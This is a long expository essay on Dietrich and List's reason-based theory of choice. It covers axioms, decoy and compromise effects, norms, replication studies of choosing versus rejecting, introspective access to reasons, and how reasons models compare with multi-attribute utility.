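Chocolate and politeness have different roles in these explanations. Coco and William never weigh the presence of chocolate in the basket, but it determines which properties they do weigh. Pauline weighs the same four properties at every party, but which fruits are polite to take changes. If another guest removes one of the two apples from the first basket, the remaining apple is the last of its kind. No fruit is polite to take any more, so she takes the bigger one, the banana. If someone puts the apple back, she takes an apple again, which is the same kind of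 reversal that Sen's guest makes.

### Which choices have a reason-based explanation?

Only some patterns of choice fit a reasons structure, and Dietrich and List identify them with two axioms. They number these 1 and 3 because Axiom 2 follows from Axiom 3. Both apply directly to choices, whereas the axioms of their 2013 theory linked an agent's preferences in different motivational states.

**Axiom 1.** If two options in a context have the same listed properties there, the agent chooses both or neither. In symbols, if B(x, K) = B(y, K), then x is in C(K) if and only if y is in C(K).

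Axiom 3 adapts revealed preference to bundles. A bundle S is feasible in a context if some available option has exactly the listed properties in S. An agent reveals a weak preference for S over T if, in some context, it chooses an option with bundle S when T is also feasible.

**Axiom 3.** If a bundle S is feasible in a context, and the agent has revealed a weak preference for S over every bundle feasible there, then the agent chooses S in that context.

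According to the characterisation theorem, a choice function has a reason-based explanation if and only if it satisfies both axioms.

Someone who is offered two small apples and will only take the one on the left violates Axiom 1, because the apples don't differ in any of the five properties. A guest would violate Axiom 3 by taking a small apple from a basket of two small apples and a big banana, and then taking the big apple from a basket of two small bananas and a big apple. Each basket offers the bundles {small, polite} and {big}. The guest chose {small, polite} the first time, so they should have taken a small banana the second time.

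This guest has an ordinary liking for apples, and the violation disappears if we add "is an apple" to the list. A violation therefore shows only that no reasons structure built from *this* list fits the choices. Dietrich and List see this dependence on the list as useful. We could ask, for example, whether someone's choice of car can be explained by colour alone, or by speed and price. But the list has to leave some properties out, because with enough properties any choices would satisfy the axioms.

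The proof uses the invariance constraint to derive Axiom 3. Suppose an agent's choices come from a reasons structure, and it once chose bundle S when bundle T was feasible. Each bundle includes the context properties of the context it occurs in, so any other context in which S is feasible has the same context properties. By the invariance constraint, the same properties are salient there, so the agent still ranks S at least as high as T. If this holds for every T feasible in the new context, the choice rule selects S, as Axiom 3 requires. Axiom 1 holds because the agent sees two options with the same properties as the same bundle.

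For the other direction, we build a structure from the choices themselves. It makes every listed property salient in every context, and ranks S at least as high as T whenever the agent has revealed a weak preference for S over T. The two axioms guarantee that this structure reproduces the choices. It is not a very believable account of William, since it has him weigh the presence of chocolate as a reason, but the theorem requires only that some structure exist. The same construction works for anyone who satisfies the axioms, so choices alone never establish that such an agent's motivation is context-variant.

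An agent's choices can force us to call their motivation context-related, at least relative to a given list of properties. If only option properties were salient, the agent would have to pass two tests, as Bonnie does. The first requires the agent to treat two options with the same option properties alike. Pauline fails it because, when offered two small apples and a small banana, she takes an apple and refuses the banana, although all three have the same option property of being small. The second requires the agent to choose the same combinations of option properties from any two baskets that offer the same combinations. Coco passes the first test but fails the second. He is indifferent between a small apple and a big banana, but takes only the banana when there is also a small chocolate-covered pear.

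### Decoys and compromises

Dietrich and List use reasons structures to derive several patterns that psychologists and economists have discussed at length. In the simplest version of each, the same properties are salient in every context.

| Pattern | Salient properties | Weighing relation |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction effect | "dominates exactly k of the available options", for each number k | a higher k ranks higher |
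| Compromise effect | "beats at least one available option on dimension i", for each dimension i | a bundle with more of these properties ranks higher |
| Checklist | P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in order of importance | of two bundles, the one that has the first property on which they differ ranks higher |
| Norm-following | "permissible in this context", and possibly others | any bundle with "permissible" ranks above any bundle without it |

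In the attraction effect, an option becomes more popular when we add a decoy that is clearly worse than it. Suppose someone is choosing between job A, which takes 30 hours a week and pays $30,000, and job B, which takes 40 hours and pays $45,000. One option dominates another if it is better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. Neither job dominates the other, so both have the property "dominates exactly 0 of the available options", and they tie. If we add job D, which takes 45 hours and pays $40,000, B dominates D, but A does not because A pays less than D. B now dominates one option and A dominates none, so the person chooses B.

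The compromise effect is the tendency to choose an option more often when it lies in the middle. If job C, which takes 50 hours and pays $60,000, is added instead of D, A beats both other jobs on hours but neither on pay, and C does the reverse. B beats C on hours and A on pay, so it has both salient properties and wins. When only A and B are on offer, each has one of the properties, so they tie.

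The compromise structure would also select B if we added the decoy D, since B has better hours than D and better pay than both other jobs. So a single reasons structure could produce both effects in this example.

Each effect also has a context-variant explanation. For the attraction effect, suppose that when a job y is on offer, "dominates y" becomes salient, and that the agent prefers a job with more of these properties. "Dominates D" is an option property because it compares a job with one fixed alternative, whatever else is available. The context affects only whether the agent thinks about it. For the compromise effect, the salient properties are "beats y on hours" and "beats y on pay" for each available y, and the agent counts the dimensions on which a job beats at least one other available job. By the invariance constraint, the list must then also contain context properties, such as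 "D is available", that distinguish one set of jobs from another.

These derivations simplify the experimental findings. The agent always chooses the dominating or middle option, whereas the original studies reported changes in how often people choose it. The agent in the attraction case also cares only about dominance, so would be indifferent between A and B however much we raised B's salary. A more realistic structure would include hours and pay among the salient properties, and its weighing relation would have to specify how much dominance counts against them.

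### Checklists and norms

Alice, the house buyer who looked at cost first, then quality, then neighbourhood, was choosing by checklist. If we treat her criteria as yes-or-no properties, an affordable house of poor quality in a bad neighbourhood beats an expensive one of good quality in a good neighbourhood. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 rank every possible bundle of these properties in the same order, because each weight exceeds the sum of those after it.

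A checklist of option properties is compatible with the classical theory, although Dietrich and List present checklists as one of several non-classical ways of choosing. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti show in *A million answers to twenty questions* that choosing by checklist is nearly equivalent to maximising utility. They add that a checklist is a quick way to do this, since even a short one can distinguish very many options.

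A checklist departs from the classical theory only if it changes with the context or contains a context-related property. Pauline's weighing relation is a checklist with polite first, then big, then medium. She follows a norm because polite, the relational property, comes first.

Bossert and Suzumura model norms differently, as lists of forbidden pairs. Each pair consists of a set of available options and an option that one may not choose from that set. For Sen's guest, the norm forbids y when the available options are x and y. The agent then chooses the best permitted option according to an ordinary preference order. This explains the guest's choice without a theory of how people perceive options. But Bossert and Suzumura assume that a norm always permits at least one option. A reasons structure also covers the case where the norm forbids every option, as when Pauline finds a basket with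 one fruit of each kind and takes the biggest. It also gives reasons for the choice among permitted options, which Bossert and Suzumura leave to the preference order.

Some norms concern features of the context other than the relation between an option and its alternatives. Dietrich and List describe a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president have followed the proper procedures, and against it if they have not. We can explain this with an option property, "reform", and a context property, "proper procedure". The professor ranks {reform, proper procedure} above {proper procedure}, but ranks the empty bundle above {reform}.

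No additive weights can produce this ranking, because the first comparison requires "reform" to have a positive weight and the second requires a negative one. More generally, a context property is true of every option, so in an additive model it adds the same amount to each and can't change which one ranks highest. It can matter as a reason only if it changes the importance of something else, as holists think reasons often do. An atomist would have to replace the option property and the context property with a single relational property, such as being a reform that came about fairly.

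### Lapses and principles

Classical theory treats William's greed and Pauline's politeness as the same sort of failure, since neither fits a preference order over fruit. Dietrich and List want to separate them. They suggest that context-variant motivation is often a sign of *bounded rationality*, meaning that the agent falls short of classical standards because of framing, rules of thumb or similar influences. They suggest that context-related motivation is often a sign of *sophisticated rationality*, meaning that the agent cares about something the classical description of the options leaves out.

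The main argument is that William's concerns shift because of a smell, which has no bearing on whether he should be polite. Pauline's concerns stay the same, and she applies them to situations that really differ. The professor also has a consistent attitude towards fair procedure.

*Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List, 2013), an early version of the 2016 theory, defines a framing effect as a choice reversal caused by context-variance. Suppose one label makes "80% fat-free" salient and another makes "20% fat" salient. A shopper ranks {80% fat-free} above the empty bundle and the empty bundle above {20% fat}. Choosing between a yoghurt with both properties and a dessert with neither, the shopper buys the yoghurt under the first label and the dessert under the second, despite learning nothing new about the yoghurt.

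Dietrich and List offer both links only as tendencies, and some of their own examples are exceptions. Protection against UV radiation might be salient to a shopper on a sunny day but not on a cloudy one, which is context-variant yet sensible. They also class buying any banana bigger than the average of its batch as a simple rule of thumb, although being bigger than average is a relational property.

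The job seeker who falls for a decoy is harder to classify, because two explanations predict the same choice. One is that the person always cares how many alternatives a job dominates, which would count as sophisticated. The other is that the decoy draws attention to a comparison the person would otherwise have ignored. Dietrich and List discuss a similar pair of explanations for people who judge options against a reference point, such as the status quo. They say the right explanation depends on the psychological question of whether the agent truly cares about the relation to the reference point or is affected by it subconsciously.

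The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, is not entirely convinced that variable salience is needed. He points out that we can explain choices that depend on the menu without it, as with Pauline, whose salient properties never change. Variable salience plays a larger role in explaining framing, but there he objects that the theory must count two descriptions of the same fact as different properties. Dietrich and List allow for this, but it means that the modeller's list of properties has to include every wording that might affect someone's choice.

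Schwarz also objects that they give no informative account of what makes a property salient. If someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a structure in which only the cup's colour is salient predicts the same choice. The distinction between lapses and principles has the same problem, because it depends on what the agent was responding to.

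Dietrich and List propose using evidence other than choices, including what people report about themselves. They suggest that people may be more aware of the properties they are considering than of the features of the context that made those properties salient. William could correctly say that he took the banana because it was big, without knowing that the chocolate influenced his choice.

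## Do people choose by reasons, and do they know which?

Psychologists were testing a looser version of reason-based choice twenty years before Dietrich and List (2013) published their theory. In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) proposed that people facing a hard decision look for reasons that would settle it and that they could defend to themselves and others. Their account has no formal weighing relation, and they concede that almost anything can count as a reason, which makes it easy to rationalise any decision afterwards. So they looked for situations in which the available reasons change but the value of the options doesn't.

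One of their examples comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who asked people to make two gift packages equally attractive. Package B contained $20 in cash and an $18 coupon book. Package A contained a $32 coupon book, and each person filled in how much cash it would need to be as good as B. A week later, they chose between the packages. If the two were equally attractive to them, they should have been as likely to choose either, but 88% chose the package with more of whatever they considered more important, cash or coupons. They could already have allowed for that importance when they filled in the amount, but it seems to have counted for more when they had to choose, perhaps because it gave them a way to justify the choice.

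### Awarding and denying custody

Shafir and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 170 people imagined serving on the jury in a custody case. Half of them decided which parent should get sole custody of an only child, and the other half decided which parent should be denied it.

| Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|
| average income | above-average income |
| reasonable rapport with the child | very close relationship with the child |
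| relatively stable social life | extremely active social life |
| average working hours | lots of work-related travel |
| average health | minor health problems |

In the first group, 64% awarded custody to Parent B, so we would expect about 36% of the second group to deny it to B, but 55% did. Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, attributes this to people giving more weight to advantages when they choose and to disadvantages when they reject. Parent B is the *enriched* option, with more advantages and more disadvantages, while Parent A gives people little reason to either award or deny custody.

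A reasons structure could produce this pattern if we count the question as part of the context. Suppose "award" makes only B's income and closeness to the child salient, and "deny" makes only the travel and the health problems salient. B then wins under the first question and loses under the second, with the same weighing relation. But on Shafir's explanation the weights change, which a fixed weighing relation does not allow. The percentages are consistent with either explanation.

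The result has not held up well with the original materials. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) gave the custody problem to 7,901 people; 45.5% awarded custody to B and 47.6% denied it. The two figures total 93%, compared with 119% in the original study. In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems showed the original effect, two showed the opposite, and four showed neither. The overall effect size was −0.01, compared with 0.32 in the original.

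They found more support for *accentuation*, an explanation that Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997. People may feel more need to justify choosing something than rejecting it, and so give every difference between the options more weight when they choose. An enriched option would do better when people choose than when they reject if most people like it, and worse if most people dislike it. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (2024) also favours this account.

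These differences may also partly reflect simple response errors, which Shafir and Cheek (2024) mention as a contributor in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*. The table compares the results that Chandrashekar and colleagues obtained for the seven problems with two options with those expected if one in five people asked to reject an option mistakenly named the one they preferred. The one-in-five rate is a guess.

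| Problem | Chose the enriched option (%) | Kept it when asked to reject one (%) | Predicted by one error in five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 54.3 | 52.5 | 52.6 |
| Holiday | 44.4 | 48.6 | 46.6 |
| University course | 54.5 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Lotteries, first pair | 81.7 | 68.8 | 69.0 |
| Lotteries, second pair | 85.2 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Ice cream | 56.4 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| Political candidates | 9.3 | 29.1 | 25.6 |

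The guess comes within five points of the result in six of the seven problems. An error rate of one in five is high, but the participants worked through all eight problems online, one after another. If careless answers can explain this much, the replication is weak evidence that the question changed anyone's reasons or how much weight they gave them.

However, neither mistakes nor accentuation can explain the original custody result, because they can shrink a majority but not reverse it. In 1993, a majority awarded custody to B and a majority also denied it to B. Shafir and Cheek argue that the replications failed because the descriptions have aged. Parent A was supposed to be bland, but the people they asked rated average working hours 2.0 and a relatively stable social life 2.6 on a scale from −5 to 5. They wrote two new versions with a blander Parent A. In the first, which also changed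 Parent B, 71% awarded custody to B and 57% denied it. In the second, which kept B exactly as in 1993, the figures were 67% and 52%. More than 550 people took part in each.

Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, reply that the new versions cover only one of the eight problems. They add that the 1993 ratings are not available, so nobody can check whether the features have changed in meaning. The custody effect is probably real for some descriptions of the parents, but researchers can't yet predict which ones.

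### When no reason is decisive

If people need a reason to choose, they should hesitate when they have good reasons for choosing different options. Shafir and colleagues report a test by Tversky and Shafir, who asked students to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale of CD players. Each of three groups saw a different offer.

| On offer | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
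| a popular Sony for $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| the same Sony, and a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| the same Sony, and an inferior Aiwa for $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

On the standard theory, someone who would rather buy the Sony than wait might switch to the better Aiwa if it is also available, but should not switch to waiting. When the other player is the inferior Aiwa, people have an extra reason to buy the Sony, because it is both cheaper and better.

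The students might also have inferred something about the market from the second player, for instance that good deals are common. To rule this out, Tversky and Shafir offered 80 students a real choice between keeping $1.50 and exchanging it for a pen worth about $2. When only a metal pen was available, 75% exchanged the money, but when a pair of plastic pens was also available, only 47% exchanged it for either option.

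In another of their experiments, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The holiday was bought by 54% of those who imagined passing, presumably as a reward, and 57% of those who imagined failing, presumably as a consolation. But among those who imagined that they would not get their result for two more days, only 32% bought it, and 61% paid a $5 fee to put off the decision until they knew.

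Waiting makes sense for a student who would go to Hawaii only after passing. But when Tversky and Shafir gave both versions to another group, two thirds made the same choice in each, so the exam result would not have changed most students' plans. These results are hard to reconcile with Dietrich and List's account of uncertainty unless salience changes. If the same properties motivate a student throughout, and buying has the higher expected utility after either result, it must also have the higher expected utility before the result is known. A reasons model could account for the results if "reward" and "consolation" become salient only once the student knows which applies. The experiment suggests this, but it did not measure what the students were thinking about.

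### How robust are decoy effects?

A reasons structure can produce the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding an option makes another one more popular. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first demonstrated the attraction effect in 1982, with hypothetical products. Shafir and colleagues report a version with real ones. Of 106 people offered $6 or an elegant Cross pen, 36% took the pen. When 115 others could also choose a distinctly less attractive pen, 2% took the worse pen and 46% took the Cross pen. In a comparable experiment with microwave ovens, the share choosing a $180 Panasonic rose from 43% to 60% when a worse deal on a $200 Panasonic was added. The Cross pen's gain could be due to chance, but the $180 Panasonic's probably isn't.

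They report a similar result for compromises. People divided evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When a $470 camera was also available, 57% took the $240 camera, and the rest split about equally between the other two. These people had seen all the cameras beforehand, so adding the $470 one gave them no new information.

All of these results violate *regularity*, the condition that adding an option never increases the share of another. Simonson's 1989 experiments provide some evidence that reasons are responsible. As Shafir and colleagues describe them, people who thought aloud while choosing mentioned that one option was clearly better than the decoy, or that it was a compromise. The attraction effect was also stronger among people who expected to have to justify their choice to others. This expectation could make "easy to defend" a salient property of an option without changing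 the option itself.

In 2014 two teams questioned how general the attraction effect is. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when they described products with numbers, but it usually disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products themselves. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn obtained only 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect should not appear when people fail to notice that one option dominates another, or when they already have a firm preference. This is reasonable, because a property that nobody notices can't be salient. But unless researchers separately measure whether people noticed the dominance, they can use this reply to explain any failure to find the effect. The defence of Axiom 2 against the Bordeaux story has a somewhat similar problem.

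Later work has narrowed the attraction effect but not eliminated it. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) says that the effect once seemed large and replicable but that its scope is now in doubt. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes it as robust when people choose between things they value, but reports inconsistent and sometimes reversed findings for perceptual judgements. According to an older meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, decoys violate regularity only when they favour the higher-quality brand.

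Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, found the effect in choices between gambles, but it was smaller than earlier work suggested and varied a lot between people. Castillo also found that people give an attribute more weight when its range increases. In the example of the two jobs, the decoy had longer hours than either, but its pay fell between theirs, so it widened only the range of hours. Someone who gave hours more weight as a result would lean towards job A, which had the shortest hours, while someone impressed that job B dominates the decoy would lean towards B. A decoy may thus change both the reasons and their weights, with opposite effects on the choice. A model with a fixed weighing relation can directly represent only the change in reasons.

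### Elimination by aspects

Perhaps people use reasons without weighing them. In 1972 Tversky proposed such a theory, *elimination by aspects*. An aspect is a desirable property. The person picks one at random, with important aspects more likely to come up, and eliminates every option that lacks it. They repeat this with other aspects until one option is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share do not affect the choice.

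Suppose someone is choosing between three flats. Flat X is cheap and has a balcony, flat Y is cheap and has a bath, and flat Z is central. "Cheap" and "central" each have an importance of 4, and "balcony" and "bath" each have an importance of 1, for a total of 10.

- With probability 0.4, "central" comes up first, and Z wins immediately.
- With probability 0.4, "cheap" comes up first and eliminates Z. The balcony and the bath are equally likely to come up next, so X and Y each gain 0.2.
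- With probability 0.1 each, "balcony" or "bath" comes up first, and X or Y wins immediately.

So the person takes X with probability 0.3, Y with probability 0.3 and Z with probability 0.4. If Y were not available, the importance of X's aspects would be 5 and that of Z's would be 4, so the person would take X with probability 5/9, or 0.56, and Z with probability 0.44. Adding Y greatly lowers the probability of X, which it resembles, but barely changes that of Z. The Bradley–Terry model, extended to three options, can't reproduce this pattern. If it matched the probabilities for the choice between X and Z alone and gave Y the same score as X, adding Y would lower Z's probability to 0.29.

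Once "central" comes up, flat X is eliminated, whatever its other advantages. In a reasons model with additive weights, a balcony, a bath and a low rent could together outweigh the location. Even so, each run of the process is a checklist like Alice's, which a reasons structure can reproduce. Tversky's theory draws the order of the checklist at random each time, so it predicts probabilities, while Dietrich and List's theory predicts a definite choice or a tie. But elimination by aspects always satisfies regularity, so it can't explain why adding an ugly pen to the options would make a Cross pen more popular.

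Some recent evidence suggests that many people take shortcuts. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. Each home had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Another group chose between films. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices, including a full weighted sum and combinations of three shortcuts. Across all the studies, the weighted sum best described only 40% of people. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films.

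This is evidence against assuming that everyone adds up all the considerations in front of them. It doesn't confirm Tversky's theory, though, because in that theory people draw an attribute at random for each choice, and someone who uses the same attribute for 100 choices isn't doing that. When someone relies on one attribute, we also can't tell from their choices alone whether the other eight are not salient or never matter enough to change the result.

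### Can people report their reasons?

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what influenced their choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their own choices as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause. Shafir and colleagues therefore count anything that affects a decision as a reason, whether or not the person can report it.

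Like the chocolate that made William stop being polite, the position of the stockings influenced the shoppers but probably wasn't something they weighed. This fits Dietrich and List's suggestion that people know more about the properties they are considering than about what made those properties salient. But the shoppers did worse than William, because they praised the quality of one pair over identical ones, while the banana he chose really was big.

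In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues studied what they called *choice blindness*. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Those features can't have been their reasons for choosing the other face. They may have had other reasons, but they didn't remember them well enough to notice the swap.

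Morris and colleagues found that people were much better at reporting how they choose. After the 100 choices, their participants said how much weight they had given each of the nine attributes. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted the choices. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Excluding people who had used only one attribute made little difference. The 147 decision scientists asked to predict the correlation for homes had put it at 0.44, and only three had guessed as high as 0.80.

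People were less accurate at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which of the three shortcuts they had or hadn't used, still well above the 17% expected from guessing.

High correlations could also arise if people had watched themselves choose and worked out their weights afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson would suggest. To test this, Morris and colleagues asked an observer to infer each person's weights from their choices. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though only the observers were paid for accuracy. So people seem to know something about their own weights that their choices don't reveal to an observer.

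However, the conditions made accurate reporting easier. The participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they had to report weights only for a list of attributes in front of them, which someone else had selected. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had to identify the influence themselves. The two results are compatible if people can often report how they weigh the attributes they are considering, but are poor at noticing what else affects their choices.

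Even when people are given a list of attributes, they don't always know which mattered most to them. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods with nine attributes and then rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, and picking one at random would be right about 11% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in estimating which attribute mattered most, because 27 choices are not many for estimating the importance of nine attributes. People may also have less insight into how they choose food than into how they choose a home.

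Asking for reasons can also change the judgement. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. For those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler argued that listing reasons draws attention to features that are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that normally determine how much someone likes a jam.

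The two groups of students judged the jams differently, whether or not experts are the right standard for a student's taste. In reasons models, the request for reasons is a feature of the context that changes what is salient. Morris and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking about weights only after people had finished choosing. If a system asks for a person's reasons before each choice, the person may accurately report reasons that would not have influenced them had it not asked.

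## Is a reasons model only a utility function in other words?

If people can't always report their reasons, we need another basis for preferring a reasons model to a utility function that fits the same choices. As long as an agent's motivating reasons stay the same, Dietrich and List's 2013 theory gives the agent a single preference order, and a utility function can represent any such order over a finite set of options. Schwarz describes their proposal as a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory with some added flexibility. He likes multi-attribute utility theory, so he doesn't mean this as a criticism, but his description raises the question of what the reasons add.

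### Multi-attribute utility

Decision analysts, who advise people on choices with several competing aims, describe each option as a list of attributes and assign a utility to the list. In the simplest version, they score the option on each attribute, multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

u(x) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(x) + … + kₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ(x) is the score of option x on attribute i and kᵢ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose one laptop scores 9 for battery life and 4 for lightness, and another scores 5 and 9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first laptop wins by 7.5 to 6.2. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the second wins by 7.4 to 6. Economists have a similar tradition, which Dietrich and List trace to Kelvin Lancaster's proposal in 1966 that people's preferences over goods depend on the characteristics of the goods.

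The additive reasons model is the same formula, with a score of 1 for each property the option has and 0 for each it lacks. If reasons interact, the weighing function W assigns a number to each whole bundle, as a multi-attribute utility function also can. The added flexibility comes from M, the set of motivating reasons. Removing a property from M has the same effect as treating every option as lacking it.

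An analyst could also allow for changes of preference by refitting the weights each time, but this permits changes that Dietrich and List's theory does not. Suppose someone ranks health-care systems by whether they cover everyone, and uses low cost only to break ties. A year later, low cost comes first and universal cover breaks the ties. The analyst can account for this by swapping the weights. Dietrich and List's theory can't explain the change with these two reasons alone, because both rankings require both reasons to be motivating and the weighing relation is fixed. So even an observer who didn't know which reasons were motivating the person at the time could find a reversal that the theory rules out.

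### Redescribing the fruit

Standard choice theory is a special case of the reasons model. We can turn Iris's preferences into a reasons structure by listing the properties "is the apple", "is the banana" and "is the coconut", making all three salient in every context, and ranking them in that order. Dietrich and List admit that this explains very little, because the reason for choosing the apple is always that it is the apple.

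Turning a reasons model into a utility function is harder. Otto takes the apple when there is a coconut and the banana when there isn't, and no utility function over the three fruits can produce those choices. But a utility theorist can count an apple in a bowl with a coconut and an apple in a bowl without one as two different options, and do the same for bananas. That makes five options, and Otto's choices fit a single order over them.

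We can count how much this redescription allows. Someone who always takes exactly one fruit can choose from Otto's four bowls in 24 ways (3 × 2 × 2 × 2).

| What the utility function ranks | Patterns it can fit |
|---|---|
| the three fruits | 6 of 24 |
| the fruits, with or without a coconut in the bowl | 10 of 24 |
| each fruit in each particular bowl | 24 of 24 |

A reasons structure whose list of properties distinguishes the three fruits and includes one context property, whether there is a coconut, fits the same 10 patterns as the utility function in the second row. The two theories cover the same choices if they use the same information about the options.

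The last row has nine options, and each appears in only one bowl. We can give a utility of 1 to whatever the person takes and 0 to everything else, so no choices could refute the theory. Dietrich and List prove the corresponding result for their model. If the list contains a maximally specific property for every pair of an option and a context, such as "is the apple from the bowl with only a banana", every choice function has a reason-based explanation.

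A critic might conclude that the reasons model is empty unless someone restricts the list by hand. Dietrich and List reply that standard theory has the same problem, since it also excludes nothing until someone decides what counts as the same option. They compare both decisions to auxiliary assumptions in physics, such as Urbain Le Verrier's proposal that an extra planet, Vulcan, explained why Mercury's orbit did not match Newton's theory. This is a fair answer to the charge that their model is especially ad hoc, but it only puts the two theories on an equal footing.

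They also explain why they don't define options as bundles of salient properties. An observer can see that William took a banana, but has to infer whether he saw it as big or as impolite to take. The same slice of cake can also be the largest on one plate and the second largest on another. If we treat it as two different options, we can no longer say that a polite guest refused on one occasion what they accepted on the other. These are good reasons to keep options separate from how the agent sees them, although a utility theorist could do the same.

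### Coco with fixed salience

According to Dietrich and List's Proposition 3, every reasons structure is behaviourally equivalent to one in which the same properties are salient in every context. So variable salience alone does not behaviourally distinguish the reasons model from multi-attribute utility.

Their example is Coco, for whom size was salient only when there was chocolate in the basket. In the new explanation, "big", "medium", "small" and "chocolate-offering" are always salient. All bundles without "chocolate-offering" tie, and the others follow the order

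{big, chocolate-offering} > {medium, chocolate-offering} > {small, chocolate-offering}.

As before, Coco can take any fruit from two small apples and a big banana, because {small} and {big} tie. If we add a small chocolate-covered pear, every bundle gains "chocolate-offering", and he again takes the banana.

The same method works for any agent. We make salient every property that was ever salient, along with all the context properties. Because the invariance constraint ties salience to the context properties, we can work out from each bundle which properties would have been salient in the original structure. The new weighing relation ignores the other properties and ranks what remains as the old relation did. If the old relation is complete and transitive and there are finitely many bundles, we can represent the new ranking with one utility function.

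Dietrich and List acknowledge that the new structure may be less parsimonious and less psychologically plausible. It can also lose additivity. The original explanation could give the three sizes weights of 3, 2 and 1. With fixed salience, the tie between {big} and {small} requires "big" and "small" to have equal weights, but Coco's preference for the banana over the apples in the second basket requires different weights. So we can describe Coco as having constant weights and shifting attention, or constant attention and weights that depend on what else is present. An atomist about his reasons would prefer the first description, and a holist could accept either.

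### Equivalent explanations, different predictions

Dietrich and List reply that two explanations can fit every choice observed so far and still predict different new ones. William, for example, forgets his manners when he smells chocolate. Suppose we have seen him take a big fruit over a small one when there was chocolate in the basket, even though only the small one was polite to take. Without chocolate, we have seen him take the last medium apple over the last small banana. Now he faces a basket with chocolate whose only fruits are a medium apple and a small chocolate-covered pear, and we have never seen him choose a medium fruit when chocolate was present.

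If chocolate leaves only size salient for him, he sees the choice as {medium} against {small}. He has already ranked these bundles in the basket without chocolate, so he should take the apple. If salience is instead fixed, the bundles also contain "chocolate-offering", and he has never chosen between them, so we cannot predict his choice without adding an assumption, for example that he always likes bigger fruit when there is chocolate.

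Dietrich and List prove that predictions of the first kind are accurate if the reasons structure behind the observed choices can be extended to explain the new ones. That is a substantial condition, since William might have a further concern that his choices among the earlier baskets didn't reveal. Variable salience gives us a principled way to apply what we have learned in one context to another, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting predictions will be accurate.

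### Is there anything behind the choices?

Whether chocolate changes Coco's attention or counts as one of his reasons is a real question only if there are facts about him beyond his choices. Behaviourists in economics deny that a theory has any such facts to describe, and they treat preferences and beliefs as only ways of redescribing behaviour. In 2008 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version of this view, which they called "mindless economics". They held that choices are the only evidence for an economic theory and also its entire content, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. The two explanations of Coco would then be one theory written in two ways.

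Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposing view, *mentalism*, according to which preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons. They see no reason to limit the evidence to choices. Economists can start to use what people say or how their bodies respond, just as physicists could detect the Higgs boson once they had better instruments. Even if choices were the only evidence, a theory could still be about something else, as when archaeologists use broken pots to develop theories about how people lived. Something can also exist even if we can't observe it directly. Physicists, for example, infer electrons from the tracks they leave in a cloud chamber.

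These arguments are convincing against Gul and Pesendorfer, but they don't show that people have reasons structures. Dietrich and List's principle is to accept whatever our best-confirmed theory needs, so the reasons model would first have to become that theory. They also allow that some differences between equivalent theories may correspond to nothing real. For example, an agent's choices between lotteries determine everything about a utility function except its zero point and unit, and most economists think it is meaningless to ask whether one outcome has twice the utility of another. A mentalist has to show that the difference between Coco's two explanations does correspond to something real. Other evidence could help, such as whether he notices the sizes of the fruit when there is no chocolate.

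*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* denies that there is a sharp line between mentalist and behavioural positions. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, and the article argues that hypotheses about such states reduce to hypotheses about dispositions to respond to inputs with outputs. Even if this is right, the outputs could include what Coco says and remembers as well as what he chooses. The two explanations could then still differ, but only in the dispositions they attribute to him.

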